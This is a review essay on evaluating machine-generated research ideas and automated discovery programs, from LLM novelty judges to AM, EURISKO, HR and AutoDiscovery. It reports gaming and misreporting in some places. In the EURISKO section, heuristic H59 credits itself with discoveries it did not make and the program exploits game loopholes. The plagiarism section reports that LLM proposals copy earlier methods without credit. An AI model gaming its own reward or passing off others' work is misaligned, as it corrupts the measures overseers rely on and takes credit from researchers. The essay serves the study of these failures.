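The experts complained that many generated questions were narrow and looked like small changes to one of the background papers. A distance score would not have shown this, because when Sinhahajari and colleagues embedded the questions, the published ones were slightly closer to the background papers than the generated ones.

The machine judges could detect heavy dependence on a single source when their instructions named that fault. On a scale from 0 to 3, where 3 means heavy dependence, the published questions averaged 0.47. GPT-5.5's questions averaged 1.17, even counting only the least dependent of its five each time.

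Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that narrowness is a large part of what experts object to, because the experts' verdicts on non-obviousness often matched the machines' verdicts on narrowness. Expert 1's verdicts matched in 72% to 76% of cases, but both Expert 1 and the machines usually chose the published question, so 66% to 71% would match by chance alone. Expert 2's verdicts matched in 46% to 50% of cases, no better than chance.

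A second test also suggests that narrowness is only part of the problem. With fewer restrictions in its prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote questions that were on average no more tied to a single source than the published ones. The experts found these questions broader, but in 50 new cases they still preferred the published question 62% and 56% of the time. As a judge, Gemini scored the broader questions lower on originality than the narrow ones. It may be giving higher scores for narrowness itself, perhaps because a very specific question looks unlike anything else.

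### Verdicts that depend on the prompt

Engineers who build an AI scientist usually write their own instructions for its novelty judge, and small differences between these instructions can greatly affect the verdicts. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six judges on submissions to the 2026 ICLR conference. Each pair included a highly rated paper whose originality reviewers had praised and none had disputed. The other item was either a poorly rated paper whose originality reviewers had disputed or a machine-written idea.

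One version of the instructions included a sentence stating that reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not. Adding this sentence alone could reverse a judge's verdict on more than half of the pairs and change its accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. When a verdict reverses, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong, whether or not the reviewers were right.

Several AI scientists include warnings against trivial novelty in their prompts, but these warnings had unpredictable effects on the judges. Sternlicht and colleagues showed each judge one idea at a time and scored how well the judge separated novel from non-novel ideas, with 100 being perfect. On the set with machine-written ideas, removing the warning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 69 to 82 but lowered Claude Opus 4.5's from 78 to 70. Showing the judges five related abstracts or giving them more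 time to reason helped little overall.

A computer science professor then compared 30 pairs of ideas, one written by a human and one by a machine, without knowing which was which. The strongest judge, Claude Opus 4.6, had made what the researchers counted as a mistake on 25 of these pairs. The professor preferred the human idea in all 30 and thought none of the machine-written ideas was novel. This is good evidence that the judge was wrong about those 25 pairs, but weak evidence about how well models can generate ideas. The human ideas came from some of the best-rated papers at the conference, while the generator was an older model that received only the name of a research area and had one attempt.

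### Interesting mathematics problems

Machine judges do much better on some human-written material. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with some university mathematics to think about each of a set of problems for at least a minute, then rate how interesting they found it from 0 to 100. The 18 problems came from American school competitions or were variants of competition problems, apart from two controls. Twelve language models rated the same problems.

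Models' average ratings correlated with the human averages at about 0.69 to 0.88, depending on the model. Ratings from one half of the human raters correlated with those from the other half at about 0.85, so the best models did about as well as the data allow. But there were only 18 problems, and one of the controls was "What is 28 + 13?", which hardly anyone would find interesting. Including such an obvious case makes a high correlation easier to reach.

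The models' ratings of interest also seem to have depended more on difficulty than people's did. The squared correlation between a rater's interest and difficulty scores averaged 0.47 for people and was about 0.9 or higher for the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. More capable models did not necessarily match human ratings better. The spread of ratings from Mistral 7B, a small model, was closest to the human spread, while GPT-5's was among the furthest from it.

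The agreement largely disappeared when the problems were machine-written. Three models wrote 90 competition problems, the researchers removed the faulty ones, and 30 new participants rated problems from the remainder. The best of the twelve models had a correlation of only 0.34 with the human ratings, which was not statistically significant. That significance level implies the test used only about 24 problems, so a moderate correlation is still possible, though one as high as 0.88 is very unlikely.

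Mishra and colleagues suggest that machine-written problems differ in kind from human ones, since their embeddings formed separate clusters. This would be a serious problem for AI scientists, whose judges mostly see machine-written ideas. It also weakens Tong and colleagues' argument that language models can evaluate their idea generator because the same models rank human papers accurately. However, the raters in the mathematics study were not mathematicians, and a puzzle can be fun without being important to research.

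### Looking for the original

Experts can also be wrong about novelty if they don't know the paper an idea resembles. The best-known evidence that machine ideas are novel comes from experts who read proposals without being told to look for copying. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University compared ideas by 49 language-processing researchers with ideas by a program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A panel of 79 researchers who didn't know the source of each idea rated the machine ideas significantly more novel on average.

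In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that each of 50 machine-written documents had copied something, and to find the source. Of these documents, 36 were new proposals from the Stanford program, four were examples published with the Stanford study, and ten were papers by the AI Scientist. The experts gave a document a 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 if a large part of the method came from two or three papers without credit.

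Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors. The published counts imply that the experts had given 24 documents a 4 or 5, and that the authors' replies covered 18 of these, confirming 12 and lowering the score of six. Confirmed cases therefore make up 24% of the 50 documents, or 36% if the six without replies also count. With so few documents, the true rate of confirmable cases could plausibly be from about 14% to 37%.

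In one confirmed case, much like "Tai's model", an example from the Stanford study proposed "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a way to estimate how sure a language model is of its answers. Its steps matched those of a 2023 paper one to one, with the "weighted adjacency matrix" renamed a "resonance graph". The Stanford reviewers had not noticed the match, but the researchers who wrote the 2023 paper agreed that the method was theirs.

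The Stanford program's own checks did not catch it either. It searches the literature for similar papers and asks a language model whether any is substantially the same as the proposal, but this step removes only about 1% of proposals. To find out why, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 real papers as new proposals. The table shows how many of these two language models recognised.

| Information available | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
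|---|---|---|
| The original paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| A literature search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Memory only | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Both models were good at recognising a copy when shown it beside the original, so the main difficulty was finding the original. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, found none of the 36 disguised papers the researchers submitted. The test included no honest proposals, so it doesn't show how often the methods would raise false alarms.

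The study's greatest weakness is that the experts examined only machine-written documents. Human proposals might have done just as badly if 13 suspicious experts had examined them, so the result doesn't show that models copy more than people do. A score of 4 is also an ambiguous measure of novelty, because taking parts of a method from three papers without credit is bad practice but may still produce a new combination.

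Nobody seems to have published a direct reply or repeated the study. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that language models routinely restate existing work without credit, especially in theoretical fields, but it does not add a new count of cases. The professor who read 30 pairs for Sternlicht and colleagues provides some independent support, although judging an idea not novel is a weaker verdict than identifying the paper it came from.

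Repetition within the program's own output was even more common. In the Stanford study, Claude generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, and only about 200 remained after near-duplicates were removed. Gupta and Pruthi generated 500 per topic and kept 138. The Stanford study generated eight times as many ideas per topic but ended up with only about 45% more distinct ones.

### From proposal to experiment

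An idea that is new and sounds promising may still not work. In a follow-up to their first study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the machine ones. Each researcher chose some preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without knowing whether a person or a machine had written it. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and spent 103 hours on average (94 for machine ideas and 113 for human ones). Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas, read the papers and the code.

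The table compares the average scores, from 1 to 10, with those that the same ideas had received as proposals.

| Score | Human, before | Human, after | Change | Machine, before | Machine, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
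| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

After the experiments, the machine ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures. The machine ideas went from ahead of the human ideas to behind them on every measure, but this reversal is less certain. When each idea's reviews were averaged into one data point, none of the four differences after the experiments was statistically significant. When each of the 181 reviews was treated as a separate data point, human ideas were significantly ahead on excitement, effectiveness and overall score, but not on novelty. Averaging is safer, because four or five reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence about human and machine ideas in general.

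The researchers who carried out the ideas could not alter the central method, but they made about three changes per idea to the details of the experiments, such as using a different dataset or a newer language model. One machine proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist. Reviewers thought the researchers had followed the machine proposals about as closely as the human ones.

For six of the 24 machine ideas, and none of the human ones, the researchers replaced the planned human raters with automatic scoring to save time and money. One plan was to have native speakers judge whether a model's answers suited their culture. A reviewer of the proposal had called this a possible major contribution, and a reviewer of the finished paper complained that it was missing. When Si and colleagues left out all six ideas, the machine ideas' scores still fell significantly more than those of the human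 ideas.

### Luck and stricter reviewing

Regression to the mean could produce part of this gap. Very high scores usually contain some luck, so a second measurement tends to be lower even if nothing has changed. On the overall score, machine ideas lost 1.35 points more than human ideas, which is the sum of their lead before the experiments (0.79) and their deficit afterwards (0.56). If the lead had been pure luck, new reviewers should have given both groups the same average. Even without hidden faults, machine ideas would then have lost 0.79 points more than human ideas, which is more than half of the observed difference.

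Luck is unlikely to explain the whole lead, however, because the lead was statistically significant on all four scores and nobody had picked these ideas for their high ratings. A kind of selection may have happened earlier, when a machine judge ranked the program's proposals in a tournament before any reviewer saw them. If the tournament favoured proposals that sounded impressive, and the same things impressed the first reviewers, the lead would be repeatable but would still disappear once there were results to judge.

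The two panels also applied different standards. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work, and one wrote that the paper would deserve acceptance if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of the finished papers considered the results, as well as missing comparisons and computing costs that the first panel had hardly mentioned. Stricter reviewing alone should have lowered scores for human and machine ideas about equally, yet the human ideas kept almost the same scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness. Stricter reviewing can explain the gap only if the machine proposals had more faults that were easy to miss before the work was carried out, which is close to what Si and colleagues conclude.

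The fall in novelty ratings is the oddest result, because running an experiment doesn't change how far an idea differs from earlier work. Some similar papers may have appeared in the meantime, but that would have affected the human ideas too. Reviewers probably find it hard to separate novelty from their general opinion of a proposal. If so, the novelty ratings in the 2024 study partly measured how promising the ideas sounded. A second panel that rated the original proposals without seeing the results could have separated these explanations, but the study did not include one.

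An idea's score as a proposal was also a poor predictor of its score after the experiments. For machine ideas, the correlation was −0.02 for novelty, −0.32 for excitement and −0.09 for the overall score. With only 24 ideas, none of these correlations differs reliably from zero. The true correlation for the overall score could be as high as about 0.3, so lightly filtering ideas by expert rating might still help a little.

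Machine judges have similar trouble. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, gave a judge 26 pairs, each containing an idea that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite of it. The judge rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and access to the literature did not prevent such mistakes. It therefore preferred the tested version in at most 16 pairs, which is not reliably better than chance.

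### Comparisons with newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the ideas for both Stanford studies, is now an old model. The largest recent comparison, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), gave six language models a collection of papers published up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science. It then compared the proposals with papers published in those areas between January and August 2026.

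A language model summarised each paper and proposal under five headings, which were the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Another checked whether any of the five proposals most similar to a paper agreed with it under each heading. Rare agreements count for more, with a weight of

*w* = −log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of the 2026 papers that agree with another 2026 paper under that heading. If half of them share a type of contribution but only one in 32 shares a research plan, the weights are 1 and 5.

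The proposals reached only about 18% of the level at which the human papers matched one another. They did better on problems and motivations than on approaches and plans. Larger groups of proposals, up to 17 times the size, still fell far short of the human level. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, because people writing in 2026 could all respond to the same new results that were missing from the models' collection. Several of the models were also small, fast versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

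Zhong, Xu and colleagues tested whether machine proposals that match no human paper are good ideas that everyone else overlooked. Experts reviewed machine proposals and 2026 papers without knowing which were which. The proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success, and those that matched no human paper did worst. In this sample, the ideas furthest from what the community went on to do were usually weaker, so a search that rewarded distance from other people's work would have favoured weaker ideas.

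Experts preferred the machine ideas in the 2024 study and the human ideas in the 2026 comparisons. In 2024 both sides were untested proposals, but RQ-Bench, *IdeaTaste* and the test by Sternlicht and colleagues all took their human ideas from written-up research. Li and Chen point out that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project began with, because researchers revise it as results come in. The 2026 experts were therefore comparing first drafts from machines with final versions from humans, so their preference does not mean that models have become worse at generating ideas. Repeating the execution study with 2026 models would put both sides through the same experiments, but nobody seems to have done this.

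## What automated mathematics systems found when a measure chose for them

A reviewer who marks down a computer science proposal may think that it won't work or that nobody needs it, and it can be hard to tell which. In mathematics the two complaints are separate, because a program can keep proving results like 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6 that are all true but worthless. To find better results, the program needs a way to choose what to work on.

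### AM and its agenda

Douglas Lenat's AM, which he wrote for his doctorate in 1976, is the best-known early program that chose what to explore. It defined concepts, collected examples of them, and recorded the patterns it found as conjectures, but it couldn't prove anything. It began with 115 concepts, mostly about sets, and stored each one as a form with 25 headings, such as "definition" and "examples". About 240 rules of thumb, which Lenat called heuristics, suggested how to fill in the headings and when to create a new concept.

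AM kept a list of up to 4,000 possible jobs, such as finding examples of prime numbers, and always did the one with the highest score. Colton, Bundy and Walsh (2000) explain in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery* that any heuristic proposing a job had to supply reasons, each with a number attached. AM calculated the score from the number of reasons and a weighted sum of their values, giving most weight to reasons for being interested in the concept itself. A concept gained "worth" if AM had reached it in more than one way or had made interesting conjectures about it, and lost worth if several searches turned up few examples.

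*AM article for AI Handbook* (Lenat, 1979) describes how AM got from sets to prime numbers. AM looked for pairs of equal sets and found very few. One of its heuristics was to loosen any condition that rarely holds, and one of the looser conditions it produced was "has the same length as", which is the beginning of counting. Once AM had multiplication, a heuristic about inverses could lead it to the divisors of a number. Another heuristic was to look at whatever gives a function an extreme value, and the numbers with the fewest divisors are essentially the primes. AM later conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes.

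Accounts differ on how many concepts AM found. According to Lenat, it defined about 300 new concepts in a couple of hours, half of them already well known in mathematics. Colton and colleagues count around 170 new concepts. In an earlier abstract, in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, Lenat claims that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in one hour. These accounts may describe different runs or count concepts differently.

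One experiment suggests that the scores helped. AM alternated between the highest-scoring job and a random one, and Lenat reports that this slowed it down by a factor of only two. But we would expect that slowdown if the random jobs achieved almost nothing, so the highest-scoring jobs were probably much better than random ones.

Those scores partly reflected Lenat's own taste, however. A user could interrupt AM at any time and name a concept, which marked it as interesting. Colton and colleagues found that 33 of the 43 heuristics for rating concepts transferred interest from elsewhere, such as from a closely related concept. If the user named division, AM was much more likely to reach the number of divisors and then the primes. Each session involved so few concepts that a little prompting could determine much of what AM found.

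### Why AM ran down

AM made discoveries less often as it moved away from its starting concepts. Lenat first attributed this to AM's inability to invent new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. Several years later, in *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) gave a less flattering explanation that also accounted for AM's early success.

AM stored the definition of each concept as a short program in the language Lisp, which tested whether something was an example of the concept. It created new concepts by altering these programs. For instance, it could turn "a set whose elements are all sets" into "a list whose elements are all lists" by replacing one word. Lisp is so closely tied to mathematics that a small change to a short Lisp program often produces another idea that mathematicians recognise. AM was really exploring short Lisp programs, and Lenat concludes that its success looks "much more like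 a fluke". As AM built new concepts on old ones, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same small changes then rarely produced anything meaningful.

If this explanation is right, the worth scores deserve less credit. When half the candidates in a search are good, even a program that chooses at random will appear to choose well. A measure matters much more when good candidates are rare, as in Lenat's later work on circuit design, where about one plausible device in 500 was interesting.

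In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1984) develop the explanation into a general claim that representation is crucial to forming theories. They also ask where the meaning of a machine's discoveries "really resides". This is a fair question about AM, because a line of Lisp counts as the concept of a prime number partly because its reader already knows what primes are.

AM's starting material may also have contained some of the answers. It included the concept of a bag, a collection that can hold the same thing more than once, which is a natural way to represent the inputs to addition and multiplication. Lenat therefore attaches little significance to AM's discovery of arithmetic. He also considers whether the heuristics seemed sensible only because they encoded known mathematics, though he doesn't believe this.

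Other researchers found it hard to tell what AM had done. In their paper *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) call the program's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance", and use it as an example of research that produces an impressive program without clearly stating what theory it supports. They also questioned how accurately Lenat had described his work, as Colton and colleagues recount, and Lenat published a reply. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich considered AM a successful program but a failure of method, because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it worked and why it stopped. By 1987, as Haase remarked in *Discovery Systems*, no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared.

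Without those follow-up studies, nobody can divide the credit for the primes among the worth scores, the Lisp code and Lenat's prompting.

### EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, was supposed to invent its own heuristics and so solve the problem he had first seen in AM. It treated each heuristic as a concept like any other, with a worth from 0 to 1,000 meant to reflect how useful the heuristic had been. It could therefore create heuristics, test them, and discard the bad ones.

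One of the first heuristics EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat was excited, but could not see why H59 was so good. Whenever EURISKO made a new conjecture with a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Its worth rose even though it had discovered nothing, which is a clear case of the causal variant of Goodhart's law.

This type of fault was hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code and could have altered any safeguard. Lenat eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the system couldn't change it. Another heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted, but luckily it was one of the first that EURISKO deleted.

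EURISKO's record in mathematics was modest. It started with about 200 concepts and considered another thousand over about 500 hours. It rated 200 of the new concepts as interesting, and people who inspected them later agreed. Their agreement is some evidence for its ratings, but Lenat does not describe a blind comparison with the 800 it rejected. Eleven of the 200 were useful new heuristics, but none was a powerful heuristic for set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that great minds had left little to find in such elementary mathematics, or that he had represented the mathematics too rigidly.

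EURISKO did much better at designing fleets for a science-fiction war game with more than a hundred pages of rules. Its measure was victory in simulated battles, and its fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. Many of the winning ideas were loopholes. For example, a hit reduced a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

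Lenat wanted to win the tournament, so the loopholes served his purpose, but he thought they had little application to real ships. He checked the results after roughly every 12 hours of running time and removed heuristics he considered bad. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first victory.

### Hand-coded measures in HR and Graffiti

Later programs used fewer and simpler measures, so it is easier to see what each one rewards. Colton and colleagues compared five discovery programs, including AM and their own program, HR, and found six kinds of measure: whether a conjecture fits the known examples, novelty, surprise, how many objects a concept applies to, how easy it is to understand, and how well it serves a task the user has set.

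HR stores each concept as a table of examples, and creates new concepts by applying ten rules that filter or combine tables. It scores them on measures that include:

- *Novelty*, which is higher the less often HR has seen a concept that sorts the examples into the same groups.
- *Parsimony*, which is higher for concepts with smaller tables.
- *Complexity*, which, despite its name, is higher for concepts that HR built from fewer earlier ones.

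If two concepts have identical tables, HR conjectures that they are equivalent and passes the conjecture to a separate program that tries to prove it. The *surprisingness* of such a conjecture is the proportion of the earlier concepts used in the two definitions that appear in only one of them. For example, if one definition uses concepts A, B, C and D and the other uses C, D and E, three of the five concepts (A, B and E) appear in only one definition, so the surprisingness is 0.6.

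The user decides how much weight each measure gets, and the direction of a measure is also a choice. The concept of an even prime number has only one example, 2. Colton and colleagues point out that one program might rate the concept dull because it has only one example, while another, using the same measurement, might rate it interesting because this leads to the conjecture that 2 is the only even prime.

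HR's greatest success at the time was a set of 14 sequences of whole numbers missing from the standard encyclopedia of such sequences. A mathematician had defined one of them in 1990, and Colton and colleagues believed the others were new. HR also found theorems about them. One is that if a number's divisors add up to a prime, the number of divisors is also prime. For example, 16 has five divisors (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16), which add up to 31.

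A sequence's absence from the encyclopedia is good evidence that it is novel, but infinitely many sequences are unrecorded. Colton and colleagues call these 14 sequences interesting, but showing that they are significant would require other mathematicians to find a use for them.

Graffiti, a program by Siemion Fajtlowicz, has better evidence of this kind. It makes conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Each conjecture says that one sum of numerical properties is never larger than another. For example, it conjectured that for every graph

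chromatic number + radius ≤ maximum degree + frequency of the maximum degree

The chromatic number of a graph is the fewest colours needed to colour its points so that no two joined points share a colour. The radius is related to the lengths of paths through the graph. The degree of a point is the number of lines that meet there.

Graffiti first discards conjectures whose two sides are too similar in meaning, such as the claim that a quantity is no larger than itself plus 1. It then checks whether each remaining conjecture adds anything to the earlier ones. Suppose earlier conjectures give upper limits of 5, 7 and 9 for some property on three stored graphs, and a new one gives 6, 6 and 12. Graffiti keeps the new conjecture because its limit is tighter for the second graph. This test measures novelty by what a statement implies rather than how it is worded, so a known result in new words would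 fail.

By 2000, more than 60 papers had investigated Graffiti's conjectures. Mathematicians could have ignored them, so this is fairly strong evidence that a simple measure can help find statements they care about. But Fajtlowicz supplied properties that graph theorists already found interesting, and bounds on these properties are useful because many are slow to compute. He also set aside conjectures he could easily prove and sent promising ones to colleagues. Graffiti's rules therefore removed new but trivial conjectures from a search that he had already limited to properties worth studying.

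A geometry program by Rajiv Bagai and colleagues made little use of a measure. It built diagrams step by step, starting with the simplest, and proved which ones were impossible to draw. For example, it could prove that the diagonals of a parallelogram are never parallel. Of the five programs that Colton and colleagues compared, only Graffiti and HR had added anything to mathematics.

### FERMAT and evolved measures

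In *OMNI*, Zhang and colleagues doubted that anyone could write a formula for interestingness. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) had a language model write many possible formulas and kept the ones that worked. Their approach falls between the two positions because a trained model proposes the formulas, but people can read them.

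They tested these formulas in FERMAT, an environment that represents a theory as a network of definitions, conjectures and theorems, with links that record what each item came from. A program extends the theory by applying one of nine rules for making definitions or four for making conjectures, or by sending a conjecture to an automatic prover. Suppose it starts from the relation "*y* equals *x* times *z*". One rule requires only that some suitable *z* exists, which gives "*x* divides *y*". Another rule counts the values of *x* that qualify, which gives the number of divisors of *y*. A third can fix that number at 2, which defines the primes.

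A measure of interestingness in FERMAT is a short Python program that scores an item in the context of the current theory. A fixed procedure then uses the scores to choose the next step. The method for improving these programs, EvoAbstract, works in rounds:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, reads some of the best programs so far and writes new ones.
2. Each new program guides 16 attempts to build a theory. Its fitness depends on how many items from a fixed list of known mathematics the attempts reach.
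3. Every eighth round, the language model picks out useful pieces of successful programs and stores them in a library for later programs to use.

The list for number theory has 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from a textbook. Another list has 67 items about a finite field with 27 elements, a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The table gives the average number of listed items reached with each measure in a 60-second attempt. Attempts in the first column start with zero, equality and adding one, while those in the second start with addition, multiplication and divisibility already available.

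| Measure | Number theory, from counting | Number theory, from arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Novelty | 4.50 | 5.14 | 2.26 |
| Parsimony | 4.94 | 4.85 | 2.56 |
| Applicability | 4.95 | 5.71 | 2.89 |
| Comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Hand-coded measures, equal weights | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 programs | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
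| GPT-4o, best of 64 programs | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| Evolution without the library | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

Evolution clearly beat the hand-coded measures, especially when starting from arithmetic, where it reached more than twice as many items as the best of them. The library made little difference. EvoAbstract was slightly ahead when starting from arithmetic and behind in the other two columns, and its four runs from arithmetic varied so much (a standard deviation of 10.5) that its lead could easily be chance.

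GPT-4o, a larger model, did poorly when it wrote a measure without feedback. Its programs tended to reward elaborate, well-connected concepts, and often gave high scores to irrelevant early ones. This is some evidence against the view that a language model can already judge what is interesting, at least when it has to express that judgment as a formula.

Comprehensibility, which favours items that took few steps to build, was by far the best of the hand-coded measures. This fits Lenat's explanation of AM, since elementary concepts usually take few steps to build. But a search that favours short constructions can't get very far, because the number of possible steps grows rapidly with the size of the theory.

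The comparison is not a fair test of HR. Tsoukalas and colleagues define an item's novelty as the fraction of items in the theory that have the same examples as it does. In a theory of 100 items, one that shares its examples with 19 others would score 0.2, while one with unique examples would score 0.01. If the program used this formula as printed and preferred high scores, it rewarded repetition, which is the opposite of what HR does. The parsimony measure also differs from HR's, because it counts a concept's inputs rather than the size of its table. Nobody tuned the weights of the hand-coded measures, while the evolved programs had 64 rounds to adapt to the list.

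### Rediscovery as the standard of success

Success in FERMAT meant rediscovering known mathematics. A program scored 1 for each item on the list and 0 for anything else, even a new concept that mathematicians would have valued. Worthless statements carried no penalty beyond using up some of the 60 seconds. A measure could therefore do well even if most of the theory it produced was new but trivial. To some extent this happened, as the best measures overrated equality and produced many redundant or empty statements.

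Rediscovery is still a reasonable first test, because textbooks contain the concepts mathematicians chose to keep. A measure that can't find the primes is unlikely to find undiscovered concepts of similar importance. However, Tsoukalas and colleagues scored the finished measures on the same lists that had guided the measures' evolution, so the measures may reflect general signs of a good concept or may just favour early steps that lead to the items on those lists. Some pieces in the library look general, such as one that scores the variety of rules used to form a concept, and others resemble HR's measures.

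Even by this standard, the theories stayed elementary. In number theory, the best average was about 13% of the list. Starting from counting, the programs found addition, multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors. Starting from arithmetic, they also found powers and primes. But by the time a program found the primes, its theory was so large that it could hardly find the useful next steps among all the others. In the finite field, adding any element to itself three times gives zero. The programs found this operation but never produced the conjecture that the result is always zero.

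AM had a similar difficulty almost fifty years earlier. It also reached the primes and found less as its theory grew. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran their experiments with little computation and suggest that more would help, which 60-second attempts cannot rule out.

### Solving problems that people chose

Much of the recent progress in machine mathematics has been in solving problems rather than choosing them. Tsoukalas and colleagues note that most current systems work on problems that someone has already set. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad on questions that people had written.

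In 2026, machines solved some of the open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős had already judged these problems worth asking, so the solutions are evidence of mathematical ability but not of taste in choosing problems. In October, OpenAI published 722 machine-written mathematical manuscripts. A proof checker can help establish whether such results are correct, but not whether they are significant, since it also accepts trivial statements such as 2 + 4 = 6. Whether the collection is evidence of taste depends on who chose the questions, how many other manuscripts the model wrote, and whether people or a program decided which ones to publish.

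## What automated experiment and data-analysis systems found

Programs that analyze measurements have no equivalent of a proof checker, which can confirm that a mathematical result is true. A pattern they find may come from a small sample or a faulty instrument. Usually a scientist decides which patterns to look for by setting a research question. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) instead gave language models a dataset without a question and rewarded them for testing hypotheses whose results changed a model's stated beliefs.

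### How AutoDiscovery measures surprise

Each test has five steps:

1. A language model plans an experiment that needs only the dataset, and proposes a hypothesis about the outcome.
2. Before the experiment, a model says 30 times whether the hypothesis is true or false. The answers can differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
3. A model writes code for the experiment and gets up to six attempts to make it work. Other models interpret the output and check it against the plan.
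4. The model from step 2 reads the result and answers another 30 times.
5. The program turns the answers into two beliefs and compares them.

If *a* of the first 30 answers and *b* of the second 30 are "true", the beliefs are

before = (1 + *a*)/32

after = (1 + *a* + *b*)/62

The second formula counts the first 30 answers again because GPT-4o's later answers tended not to reflect its earlier belief. For example, its belief that health strongly predicts lifespan fell from 0.96 to 0.51 when Agarwal and colleagues showed it 25 facts for the claim and 25 against. Combining both sets of answers gives 0.74.

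The reward for the hypothesis is 1 if the belief reaches or crosses 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If 24 of the first 30 answers are "true" but only 3 of the second 30 are, the belief falls from 0.78 to 0.45 and the reward is 1. If 8 of the second 30 are "true" instead, the belief falls only to 0.53 and the reward is 0.

This reward does not depend on the size of the surprise, although the method is named after Bayesian surprise. A drop from 16 "true" answers to 14 brings the same reward as a drop from 30 to none. If all of the first 30 answers are "true", a single "true" among the second 30 prevents a reward, so the rule is least sensitive to results that overturn a firm belief. If the model is equally undecided before and after the experiment, chance alone will produce a reward about a third of the time. Agarwal and colleagues revised the method in February 2026. The reward now grows with the change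 in belief, and the model can choose among five degrees of belief or decline to comment.

### Searching for surprises

Each new hypothesis branches off an earlier one, and the model that writes it sees the previous results on that branch. To decide which branch to extend, the program gives each a score:

score = share of surprising results + *C*√(2 log *N* ÷ *n*)

Here *n* is the number of tests on the branch, *N* is the number on its parent branch, and *C* sets how strongly the search favours branches with few tests. Suppose *C* is 1 and the parent has had 13 tests. A branch with 4 surprises in 10 tests scores 1.12, and a branch with 1 surprise in 3 tests scores 1.64, so the program extends the second.

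Agarwal and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets, covering subjects such as freshwater fish, mortgages, football and Alzheimer's disease, and allowed it 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5% to 29% more surprising hypotheses than other search methods did and came first on 17 of the datasets. When they replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, a reasoning model, AutoDiscovery did no better than a simpler search that always followed the most successful branch.

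These results show that the search is good at finding rewards, but they don't show that the rewards are worth having. Agarwal and colleagues also tried a program that ran simple statistical tests on up to a million subsets of a dataset. It took less than ten minutes, but many of its results repeated the same relationship in slightly different subsets.

### More surprising, but no more interesting

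Agarwal and colleagues had three people rate each of 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets. The hypotheses came from searches that used four different rewards. One reward was Bayesian surprise, and the other three were a model's direct judgments of whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reward used in the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful, according to people |
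|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says "surprising" | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says "interesting" | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says "useful" | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

About two-thirds of the discoveries that counted as surprising for the model also surprised people, a far larger share than under any other reward. But the choice of reward made almost no difference to how interesting or useful people found the hypotheses. Even rewarding a model's own judgement of interest did not produce hypotheses that people found more interesting.

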